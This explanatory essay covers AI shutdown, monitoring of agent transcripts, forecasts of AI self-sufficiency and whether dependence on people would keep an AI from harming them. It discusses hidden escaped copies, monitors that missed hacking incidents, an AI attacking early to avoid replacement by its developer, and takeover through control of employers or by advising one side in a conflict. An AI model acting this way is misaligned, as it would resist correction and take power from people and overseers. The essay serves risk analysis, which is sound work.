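Every AI system needs electricity, so people can stop one that runs on a single machine in a known place by cutting the power. Stopping an AI service that runs in many buildings and countries depends on several other conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats control as a property of the whole system of people, institutions and machines, which a switch alone cannot provide.

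A developer can stop an AI system by withdrawing the model, a cloud company by closing the account, and an electricity company by disconnecting the building. They have different legal powers and different reasons to hesitate. A developer loses revenue and customers' trust if it stops its main product over a false alarm. An electricity company could be sued if it cuts off a paying customer without a clear legal basis. In June, the Commerce Department relied on what Whittaker calls an "obscure" export-control directive. It barred foreigners from using the models but did not mention a general shutdown.

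Governments can settle much of this in advance by deciding who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. Anthropic's quick response suggests that a company will comply promptly with an order it considers binding. A government with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it against companies it dislikes, and a clear law would make such abuse easier to challenge.

**Whether anyone notices in time.** One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, had missed it because it did not include all the tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Suppose a person could read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, for 250 days a year. Reading them all would take:

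481,000,000 ÷ (60 × 8 × 250) ≈ 4,000 years of work

Anthropic's software picked out 9.2 million transcripts. One person would need about 77 years to review them, so the company had Claude do it. People can therefore control large numbers of agents only with the help of other AI systems, which they have to be able to trust.

Automatic monitoring can work much faster than a search after the event. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch and block the behaviour in these incidents, although one of its methods for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. It tested the monitors on incidents it already knew about, and these are easier to catch than a new kind of problem. Developers can also reduce the need for quick detection by giving agents less access, which limits the harm a mistake can do before someone finds it.

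Companies run their models in many data centres, so cutting the power to one building would not stop a model. The developer can still stop all its own copies through the software it uses to manage them, as Anthropic did in June.

Stolen or published copies have no such central control. Someone has to find each one, and a server that uses 14 kilowatts does not stand out on the electricity grid or in a satellite image. The equivalent of millions of H100 chips is in use worldwide, so a search for a dozen of them could easily fail.

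Even so, a hidden copy would face serious limits. It would need someone to provide a server or pay for one, and cloud companies could be required to check their customers' identities. It could not train a large successor on one server, and without technicians it would stop at the first serious hardware fault. Spreading to more machines would make it easier to find. A thousand copies would need about 14 megawatts of power, plus cooling, and chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These limits apply as long as AI needs people to build and repair its machines. They offer some protection against a slow build-up of computing power, but much less against harm that one copy could do in a few days.

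A government can shut down a model at home but has no authority over a similar model abroad. It may also leave a model running because it fears that shutting it down would give a rival an economic or military advantage. Control over the supply of chips gives the United States and its allies some influence over other countries, but that influence will weaken as China's chip industry grows.

Countries could agree to stop or slow AI development together. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to its pace. Inspectors could check chips more easily than software, because they can compare sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Epoch AI estimates data centres' power from public evidence, which suggests that inspectors could notice a secret site of several hundred megawatts, at least if it looked like a normal data centre. This evidence would not show what the chips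 were doing, so inspectors would need to enter the buildings to check an agreement that banned one kind of training but allowed other uses.

A shutdown becomes harder to order when people depend on the system. The outages at Google's London data centre and Amazon's Gulf sites showed that many banks and other organisations can depend on a few buildings. If hospitals relied on an AI service to prioritise patients, or banks relied on one to check payments, the official who ordered its shutdown would have to accept that some harm was certain in order to avoid a danger that might not be real. Cutting power to the building could also stop unrelated services that share it.

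Sienicki and Sienicki warn that reliance on AI could reduce people's control gradually, without any single accident or decision. Each hospital or bank might have good reasons to replace a manual procedure with an AI system. Years later, the staff who knew the old procedure would have left, and nobody would know how to work without the AI system. People could still shut the systems down, but doing so would be so disruptive that a threat to do it would no longer be believable. This could happen even if no AI system resisted shutdown or had hostile aims.

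Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate work to AI and still keep the right to decide, as well as other ways to do the work. A selective shutdown is also less disruptive than a complete one. The order in June covered only two models, so Anthropic's customers could switch to its other models or to a competitor. Operators of large data centres could list in advance which services are essential and which can stop immediately. Training runs would usually be among the first to stop, because they save their progress regularly and no patient or bank customer is waiting for the result.

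Organisations need to test their fallback plans. Google's London site had backup generators, but they did not start when the site needed them. Similarly, a hospital that has never worked for a day without its AI system has no good reason to assume that its staff could do so in an emergency. If an organisation regularly turned the system off and used its fallback, it would find out what its staff can no longer do by hand while there is still time to retrain them.

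## Could AI systems maintain and reproduce themselves without people?

AI needs people to repair its machines and build new ones, which limits what a model could do if it escaped its owner's control. That limit would disappear if AI systems and robots could do all of this work themselves. They can't today, and forecasts for when they could do so range from the early 2030s to never.

### What the AI systems would have to do

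In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if, after every human had died, it could keep making copies of itself until it reached a hard physical limit, such as the amount of AI the Earth can support. It would start with the chips, power stations, factories and robots it already had.

| Requirement | What the work includes |
|---|---|
| Repair | Finding and replacing failed chips, pumps and cables, and eventually whole buildings |
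| Power | Maintaining power stations and lines, and building more |
| Mining | Digging up quartz and other minerals and purifying them |
| Chip making | Running fabs, and building and repairing the machines inside them |
| Robots | Building and repairing the robots that do all the other work |
| Adaptation | Replacing scarce materials and coping with heat, pollution and solar storms |

The AI population could grow for a while without new hardware. If the AI systems compressed their models to half the size, about twice as many copies would fit on the same chips. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually, and further copies would then need new chips and more power.

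*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) splits the problem into 21 technologies, including self-diagnosis, a supply of spare parts and protection from weather and animals. It concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. The list is more useful than the time estimate, because Yamakawa rated the technologies' difficulty by asking language models such as ChatGPT.

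AI self-sufficiency depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI system could control robots well enough to run every power station, but electricity companies still employed people for the job. If those people died, there would be no robots in place to take over, and most grids would fail within days. The system would then need another source of power before it could build anything.

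Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate as quickly as they can because it would make production faster and cheaper. If a supplier was slow, an AI company could do that supplier's work itself. Such rapid automation is plausible for AI companies and chip designers, which already use AI heavily, but less convincing for electricity grids and mines, which are regulated and use the same equipment for decades.

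### Ten years or fifty

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this forecast with her in 2026 (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee puts the chance of such a population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

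Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and office work at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Lee bases his mainly on the robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still a rare sight. Waymo's driverless cars also work now, but Lee expects the company to need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

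These examples show that a working robot can take a long time to spread, even when it needs no further breakthrough. They are weaker evidence about a world where AI systems do the engineering. Starship also had thin profit margins, while AI companies would pay a great deal for robots that could speed up chip production.

### Are the hands or the software the problem?

Lee argues that humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, can't handle objects nearly as well as people can. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can hold something fragile with just enough force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have little suitable data to learn from.

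Cotra thinks the software is probably the bigger problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Those cars also show that a machine can do a job without copying human senses. Their cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but radar and laser sensors compensate, and other sensors might do the same for a robot's hand.

Remote control can help test the two explanations. If a person can do a job by steering a robot's hands from a distance, the hands are good enough and better software could do the job too. Students have cooked meals this way, using robots with simple grippers that they built for a few tens of thousands of dollars. That supports Cotra's view for housework, but repairing a machine in a chip factory requires much greater precision.

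Tesla is struggling with both problems. In October, Elon Musk postponed the first deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to outside customers until around the end of 2027, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Musk agreed with a Tesla engineer that the hand was the main hardware difficulty, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant wear. The software isn't ready either, and Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks because it has no fleet of working robots to collect data from. According to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, the company had raised production about tenfold in recent months but still could not make the robots reliably in large numbers.

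Robots' poor hands might matter less in an industry that robots ran for themselves. Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. But people would have to do that redesign while they were still around, or the robots would have to do it with their crude hands.

### How long a robot lasts

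A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. Lee contrasts this with a robot that needs a new elbow motor after a week. Such robots would be a poor investment for a company, and a population of them might not be able to maintain itself.

A simple calculation gives the condition. Suppose that all the robots' work together, from mining to final assembly, produces r new robots a year for each robot that exists. If a robot lasts L years on average, the population can grow only if:

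r × L > 1

To replace themselves, robots that last five years must each produce just over 0.2 new robots per year. If they last only a month, the figure is 12. Repairs extend the robots' lives but take up working time that could have gone into building new ones. A one-month lifespan is a realistic concern, since Musk said Tesla still has to prevent wear after a month of use.

Other manufacturers report better results, though these are hard to compare:

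| Robot | Reported result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 | 140 hours in a row on an electronics line, with 99.9% success | Whether it could continue for months |
| Agility Digit | More than 65,000 hours across customers' sites | How long any one robot lasted |
| Figure humanoid at BMW | More than 1,250 hours in eleven months, moving over 90,000 parts | How much repair it needed |

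The first two results come from IIoT World. The third comes from Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), which notes that Figure published the numbers and BMW has not disputed them. A full-time factory employee would work somewhat more hours than that in eleven months.

Even a robot with a 99.9% success rate would fail about once every five and a half hours if it handled one item every 20 seconds. A worker can usually pick up a dropped part and restart the line in a moment. Without workers, each failure might stop production until another robot dealt with it.

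Humanoids are also slow. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its robots are half as efficient as people, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*, and most humanoids' batteries last only a few hours. These limits wouldn't rule out self-sufficiency, because a robot population could use twice as many robots and swap their batteries, but each robot would contribute less to building the next one.

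### From thousands of robots to millions

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025.

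Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year differ widely. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The firms may disagree about which robots count as humanoids, since some have wheels instead of legs.

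Few of these robots do the kind of work that AI depends on. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together around 4,000 robots.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Cotra asks whether a steady growth trend, once it exists, should simply be extended. If companies make P robots in the first year and multiply their output by g each year, the total after n years is:

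total = P × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

Cotra used 10,000 robots a year as a starting point in the debate. The table shows how long it would take to build 100 million robots starting from that rate, and from 50,000 a year, the forecast for 2026.

| Growth in yearly output | From 10,000 a year | From 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 9 years | 7.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 13 years | 11 years |
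| Doubles every three years | 34 years | 27 years |

Wear would change these times only slightly in the two faster cases, because most of the robots would be new. With yearly doubling, seven eighths of all robots ever built are less than three years old. The number of robots needed also affects these times less than one might expect. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. With yearly doubling from 50,000, companies would reach 5 million in just under seven years, about four years before they reached 100 million.

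Whether rapid growth continues matters far more. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends current trends to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but calls this projection speculative because the present growth is "probably anomalous". The research firm Omdia is much more cautious and expects yearly shipments to pass 1 million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Parts could limit production. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, are the largest cost and have some of the least developed suppliers. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year, which would take a century to make 100 million at full speed. Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that speed.

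Useful robots might attract enough money to overcome such limits. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that manufacturers could be making a billion humanoid robots a year within five years by converting car factories and other industrial plants. Todd bases this estimate on a comparison of the amount of material in robots and cars, and counts the five years from when robots can replace human physical labour.

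Robots would also get cheaper. Todd puts the cost of a humanoid in 2025 at about $100,000 and assumes that it falls by 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar power. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes about 13.3 doublings, so the cost becomes:

$100,000 × 0.8^13.3 ≈ $5,000

In other industries, costs have fallen by 5 to 40% with each doubling of production. At 5%, each robot would still cost about $50,000, and 100 million of them would cost $5 trillion instead of $500 billion. In *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000.

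Once robots could do every job in the supply chain, production would no longer have to wait for companies to hire and train workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The physicist Damon Binder gets a similar figure to the paper's estimate by calculating how fast an economy could grow if labour cost nothing and output went into expanding production (Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*). He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

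Both estimates suggest that scale alone would not delay self-sufficiency for decades. But they assume that robots can already do all the work, which is Cotra and Lee's main point of disagreement.

Lee said during the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. A tripling in 2026 looks like such a rise. But so far most of the new robots entertain people or collect data, and nobody has shown that they last.

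### The last 1% of tasks

Companies seldom need to automate a whole job. Lee points out that a cheap robot bolted to the factory floor can often do most of the work if a person brings it a box of parts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs this way, hire people for the rest, and expand production using both robots and people.

Automating almost all of the work in an industry would make it far more productive without making AI self-sufficient. If machines do 99% of the work in a mine and people do the rest, the mine can produce up to 100 times as much per worker. If those people leave and nothing else can do their work, the mine may produce nothing.

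The remaining tasks are also spread across many places. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and clear blockages at a particular mine in Chile. Even a highly skilled small group could not do all of this from one place. Some of the tasks may be rare, which makes it hard to know how long they will take to automate. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of driving situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

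Cotra answers that robots won't have to learn these tasks one at a time. Programmers once wrote separate software for chess and arithmetic, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from a broad collection of examples. She expects robots to make the same shift, from special-purpose machines to general ones that can attempt tasks they have never seen. An unexpected fault would then delay work instead of stopping it permanently.

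However, language models had an enormous supply of existing text to learn from, and robots have no equivalent. Tesla plans to have thousands of robots practise in an attempt to create one. If general-purpose robots don't appear, Lee's pattern could last a long time, because a company saves little by automating the last 1% of a job.

Cotra and Lee therefore disagree about what to watch. Lee sees humanoids as the best early sign, because a robot that can take over a person's whole job could eventually do the last 1% as well. If robotics advances but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the steps AI depends on, including specialised machines.

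### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the factories and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that workers learned it through practice and have never written it down.

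TSMC's long lead over competitors that use the same machines is some evidence for this. Those competitors have experienced engineers, so AI systems that started with only textbooks might do even worse.

Cotra replies that AI systems would learn much of the knowledge on the job, not just from textbooks, because chipmakers have a financial reason to train AI on their workers' tasks long before those workers could disappear. She also expects future AI to learn new tasks from far fewer attempts. If it met an unfamiliar fault, it could read what was available, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

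Cotra's first reply depends on how much chipmakers would gain from automating this work, and Lee isn't sure they would gain much. Machines already do most of the routine work in a fab, so replacing the remaining staff would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra thinks the benefit would come from building more fabs to relieve the chip shortage. Lee agrees that new fabs would be very profitable, but suspects that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge keeps chipmakers from building more.

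Even a very capable AI system would learn slowly by trial and error in a chip factory, because a batch of trial wafers can take months. AI systems would have to keep enough old chips running in the meantime. Detailed records would shorten the process, so the time needed would depend partly on whether fabs now record what their technicians do, including repairs that aren't in any manual.

### How many people does AI need?

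AI could need far fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI system supplies the expertise and makes all the important decisions, while people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras follow its instructions, serving as its hands and eyes. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

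Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work with help from only thousands of people. Lee first suggests tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are so varied and scattered, but then says he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

Better management could reduce the number of people needed. *The industrial explosion* guesses that AI could double workers' productivity by guiding them, then triple it by running their organisations better. If both guesses were right, AI would need about a sixth as many people for the same output. Reducing the number from millions to thousands would still require robots to do nearly all of the work.

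Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep the current AI population going, and Lee doesn't object. If the number is 20 million, 200,000 people would still be needed after automating 99% of their work, and 2,000 after automating 99.99%. Cotra considers this difference crucial. An AI system that needs millions of people depends on the cooperation of a large part of society, while one that needs only thousands might manage with a small group it had paid, persuaded or threatened.

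Nobody has carefully counted how many people AI systems need. Cotra wants researchers to record what people and machines do at each step of the supply chain, from mines to data centres. They could then estimate how many people could disappear without affecting AI, and repeat the exercise every year. If her forecast is right, the number of people AI needs should fall noticeably within a few years.

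The count would need a clear rule for shared work, such as running power grids. To find the smallest workforce that could keep AI running, researchers would have to ask which power stations, lines and factories AI would still need, and how many people those require. Data centres use about 1.7% of the world's electricity, but assigning them 1.7% of grid workers would give too low a count, because so few people couldn't keep the grids working even if every other customer disconnected.

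Researchers would also have to decide where the supply chain ends. A fab needs chemicals, the chemical plant needs valves, and the valve maker needs steel. All the workers need food, housing and medical care. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that anyone could neatly separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Researchers could start with the jobs whose absence would stop AI soonest, such as running the grid and repairing cooling systems, and work outwards.

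It may remain unclear for years whether AI has become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common and people still do a few scattered tasks. The only complete test would be to remove the people. A safer, partial test would be to run one mine, power station or chip factory for several months with nobody allowed inside, and record each time someone had to go in.

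### Routes around today's supply chain

Most forecasts so far assume that AI would need something like today's chip industry. That industry is extremely complicated, partly because companies compete on cost. AI systems that only had to survive could use slower, more wasteful methods.

AI systems might begin by salvaging what people left behind. In a scenario common in debates about AI risk, one AI system has a chip, a solar panel and two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. The robots also repair each other and build more robots from car parts. A grid failure would not stop them, because the panels would power the chips directly.

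The existing stock of AI chips could last for decades. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, the rate estimated from records of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a million would still work after about 32 years. At the 3% rate in a newer Meta job, it would take almost a century for the stock to fall to a million. Both rates come from data centres where staff looked after the cooling, so chips might fail faster without people. But AI systems could also reduce failures by running the chips more gently and keeping most of them switched off as spares.

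Getting power would be harder but not impossible. Supplying one 14-kilowatt server would take about 140 solar panels of 400 watts each, assuming they average a quarter of their maximum output, plus batteries for the night. Many rooftop systems shut down when the grid fails, so a robot would first have to rewire them. A good electrician could do this, but today's robots could not do it reliably on their own.

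The scenario also assumes that one chip can run an AI as capable as an excellent engineer. The leading models need more hardware, but the computation needed for a given ability has been halving about every eight months. If memory needs fell equally fast, a model that fills eight chips today would fit on one in two years. The argument is weaker on robots. Sceptics suspect, though no experiment has tested it, that each robot made from salvaged parts would be a little less precise than the one that built it, until none could do fine work.

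Salvage would only buy time, since a population that keeps growing eventually needs new chips. One proposal is to replace ASML's EUV machines with electron-beam lithography, in which a focused beam of electrons draws the pattern directly on the wafer. Laboratories already use this method, and it can draw finer details than EUV with much simpler equipment. But it is very slow, because the beam has to deliver enough electric charge to every part of the pattern:

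time = dose × area / current

A 100-nanoampere electron beam takes about 700,000 seconds, or eight days, to write one layer on a 700-square-centimetre wafer, assuming a typical dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a pattern that covers the whole wafer. An EUV machine can print 220 wafers an hour, so matching it would take about 43,000 single-beam machines. Machines with many beams are faster but more complicated.

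A company could not make money by drawing chips with electron beams, but the method might be enough for AI systems that could wait. One machine could draw 20 fine layers on a wafer in a little over five months, and a single wafer can hold dozens of processors. Electron beams would remove the need for one of the hardest machines to build, but the AI systems would still need pure silicon, etching equipment, vacuum pumps and the rest of the chip-making process. They could also make older, larger kinds of chip, which are easier to produce but use more power for the same work.

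The most radical proposals replace factories with biology or microscopic machines. Cotra imagines AI systems that are much more intelligent than any person and direct laboratory work to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might resemble bacteria, which multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If one microgram of such machines doubled every day and never ran out of material, it would become about 1,000 tonnes in 50 days. AI systems would then depend little on the number of humanoid robots or the quality of their hands.

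Living things can reproduce and compute without factories. Bacteria copy themselves, and brains are powerful computers that grow from food. But nobody has built a machine that both runs an AI model and copies itself from raw materials. A reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* suggests an intermediate step, in which biological robots would build ordinary mines and factories, but these robots don't exist either.

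Cotra thinks it would be hard to justify a very low probability for this route. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would probably find some solution, but he thinks it could take a new kind of technology and decades of development. He compares robots to aircraft, which fly faster than birds but can't land on a branch or match a bird's energy efficiency.

Whether AI systems could maintain and reproduce themselves without people depends largely on how far intelligence can replace experiments. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but to test an engineered cell, someone has to grow it and wait. Better predictions would reduce the number of failed attempts, and automated laboratories could run many experiments at once. At first, though, people would have to build and supply those laboratories.

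## Does dependence on people stop an AI from harming them?

If everyone died tomorrow, most power grids would fail within days, and the AI systems that run on them would stop. An AI that needed to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. It would lose that reason once AI systems and robots could maintain themselves. Even before then, needing people would not stop it from taking control of them, or from harming those whose work it could do without.

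### The self-defeat argument

In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI looked at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". People would have no warning and no defence. The research group AI Impacts answers that the AI would lose such a conflict too. Its argument has four steps:

1. An AI with long-term goals must survive to keep pursuing them.
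2. To survive, it needs electricity and working chips.
3. People run the power stations and make the chips.
4. If the AI killed everyone, it would lose its supply of both, and with them its chance of achieving its goals.

An AI that reasoned this way would leave people alive at least until it was sure that it could do their work.

The third step is true today, but Yudkowsky does not expect it to stay true. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could develop machines that copy themselves and need no human infrastructure, and that it would do so before attacking. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might learn to do everything itself, but doubts that it could be confident it had done so without practice. Robots as dexterous as people would not remove this doubt, because most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a skilled trade. The two sides disagree largely about how much an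 AI could work out in advance rather than learn by trying.

The argument also treats electricity and chips alike, although an AI with its own power supply might run for years on existing chips. A commenter on the post objects that it overlooks such partial solutions, which an AI would look for if its survival depended on them. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

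### An AI that does not plan to survive

Dependence on people might not restrain an AI that has no long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday doesn't need electricity on Saturday, so the prospect of losing power would not deter it from harming people. AI Impacts concedes this, but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to kill anyone. The usual argument for expecting an AI to seek power is that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, and this argument is much weaker for an AI without one. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that impatient AI systems, which value results now far more than results later, would gain less from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

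This reply covers only an AI that acts on its own goals. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a person can also cause harm by misusing a system that works as its developers intended. Such a person may not care whether the AI survives, or may not expect to survive themselves. AI Impacts itself mentions that some people commit murder-suicide and does not rule out an AI that would do the same.

An AI with long-term goals could also decide that an early attack was its best chance. Suppose, to keep things simple, that it compares only two probabilities:

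attack now if p > w

Here p is the AI's estimate of the chance that it could run everything without people, and w is its estimate of the chance that it would achieve its goals by waiting. With invented values of 20% for p and 90% for w, it would wait. But if it expected its developer to replace it next month with a model that had different goals, it might put w at 5%. Attacking would then look better, even though the AI thought the attack would probably fail. AI Impacts calls an attack with untested skills an unacceptable risk to the AI's future, but that is true only if waiting is safer.

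The AI's estimate of p could also be badly wrong. It might believe it had a 95% chance of running the world's power stations and chip factories when the true chance was 1%. Today's models can misjudge their own situation, as they did in Anthropic's hacking tests. Those mistakes were of a different kind, but they are a reason not to rely on an AI's caution. An AI that overestimated p could still kill the people it depended on, and would stop running soon afterwards.

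### Learning the work first

A more careful AI would practise managing without people before it attacked. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because a chip factory or an electricity grid is much harder to hide than a goal. The post also warns that people might set up the practice themselves, for instance by asking an AI to design a self-replicating spacecraft. An AI that succeeded would have shown it could manage without people.

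A secret chip industry seems very unlikely, if only because it would need ASML's machines. But an AI would not need secrecy if companies automated their own factories, mines and power stations for profit, as Cotra expects. It could wait while the robots arrived in plain view, and most people would regard them as ordinary progress.

Visible automation is a useful warning only if someone has decided beforehand how much is too much. Cotra suggests asking what a current model would do if it tried to take over this year. It would have to take steps to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for them.

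### Workers who cooperate

An AI could also avoid the problem by keeping the necessary workers alive and getting them to do their jobs. AI Impacts doubts this would be easy. The people who make chips and run grids live in many countries, and persuading all of them would be much harder than persuading a small group the AI had picked.

But the AI might not need to persuade the workers it depends on. They already work for wages, and a technician who repairs a power line can't separate the electricity that goes to a data centre from the electricity that goes to a hospital. An AI that controlled their employers' money or management could leave everyone in their jobs. It would meet far more resistance if it ruled openly and people hated it, since the workers would then know whom they were helping.

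An AI that relied on workers in this way would have to keep them alive, but they are a small part of humanity. If 20 million people keep today's AI systems going, in line with Cotra's guess, their share of the world's population is:

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25%

The true share must be larger, because these workers depend on many others. Still, the self-defeat argument gives an AI a reason to spare people only if it needs them, and it needs fewer people as machines take over more of the work.

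### What extinction would require

A team at RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could wipe out humanity, setting aside whether it would try. Vermeer (2025) reported the team's conclusions in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

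The team considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but some people would most likely survive it. The team could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, but found that either route would be immensely hard to carry out and that extinction could not happen by accident. In every case, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, win people's help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

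The last condition matters because a disaster would leave scattered survivors, and the AI would have to continue its attack after society had started to collapse. Even if 99.99% of people died, more than 800,000 would still be alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep AI running today. An AI that depended on people as much as current systems do would therefore probably stop working while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive.

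This argument is better than the one from AI Impacts in one respect, because it does not depend on the AI caring about its own survival. Even an AI that accepted its own end would have to survive until it had finished, unless its method was so fast and complete that no further action was necessary, as in the scenario Yudkowsky describes. The RAND team examined three known kinds of threat, so its work cannot rule out such a method.

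The team also did not conclude that people are safe. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. He recommends investing in AI safety research and reducing the underlying dangers, for example by cutting the number of nuclear weapons. He opposes halting AI development because people care a lot about its likely benefits.

### Taking control without killing everyone

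People worry about outcomes other than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but lose all meaningful influence over the future. The table also includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

| Outcome | Does AI's need for people stand in the way? |
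|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes, in most scenarios, until AI is self-sufficient |
| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | It gives an AI a reason to avoid this, but would not prevent a mistake or deliberate misuse |
| Permanent disempowerment | No, because people can keep working for a system they no longer control |
| A disaster followed by recovery | Only if the disaster would hit workers or equipment that the AI needs |

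Cotra thinks AI systems could take over while still needing human labour, and warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three ways people could lose power to AI. AI systems could rule over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). None of these requires an AI that can do without people.

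Human rulers have often depended on the people they ruled. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, compares an AI takeover to the European conquests of the 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final attack on the Aztec capital two years later, he had around 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so roughly 1% of his force was Spanish. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro used 168 soldiers to capture the Inca emperor, and the Spanish later ruled through a puppet emperor. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could win power in a similar way, by advising one side in a human conflict until the AI was in charge.

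The comparison has weaknesses, and Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, presents it as only suggestive. One commenter objected that smallpox and other European diseases did more to defeat the Aztecs and Incas than Spanish skill. In Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, Europeans could not conquer societies with similar technology until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo accepted part of this objection at first, but changed his mind after reading three long histories.

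Whatever role disease played, the Spanish ruled people whose help they needed. After their victory in Mexico, they broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, so the allies' usefulness did not protect them for long. But the Spanish could have survived for a while without allies, whereas an AI would stop within days if everyone who kept its power on stopped working. Those workers would therefore have a stronger bargaining position than Cortés's allies had, if they knew it and could act together.

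Redwood Research's post tries to estimate what would happen to people after a takeover. It covers cases in which AI systems that act seriously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. It puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, an average of about 35% of people would die. Together, the expected share of people killed is:

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

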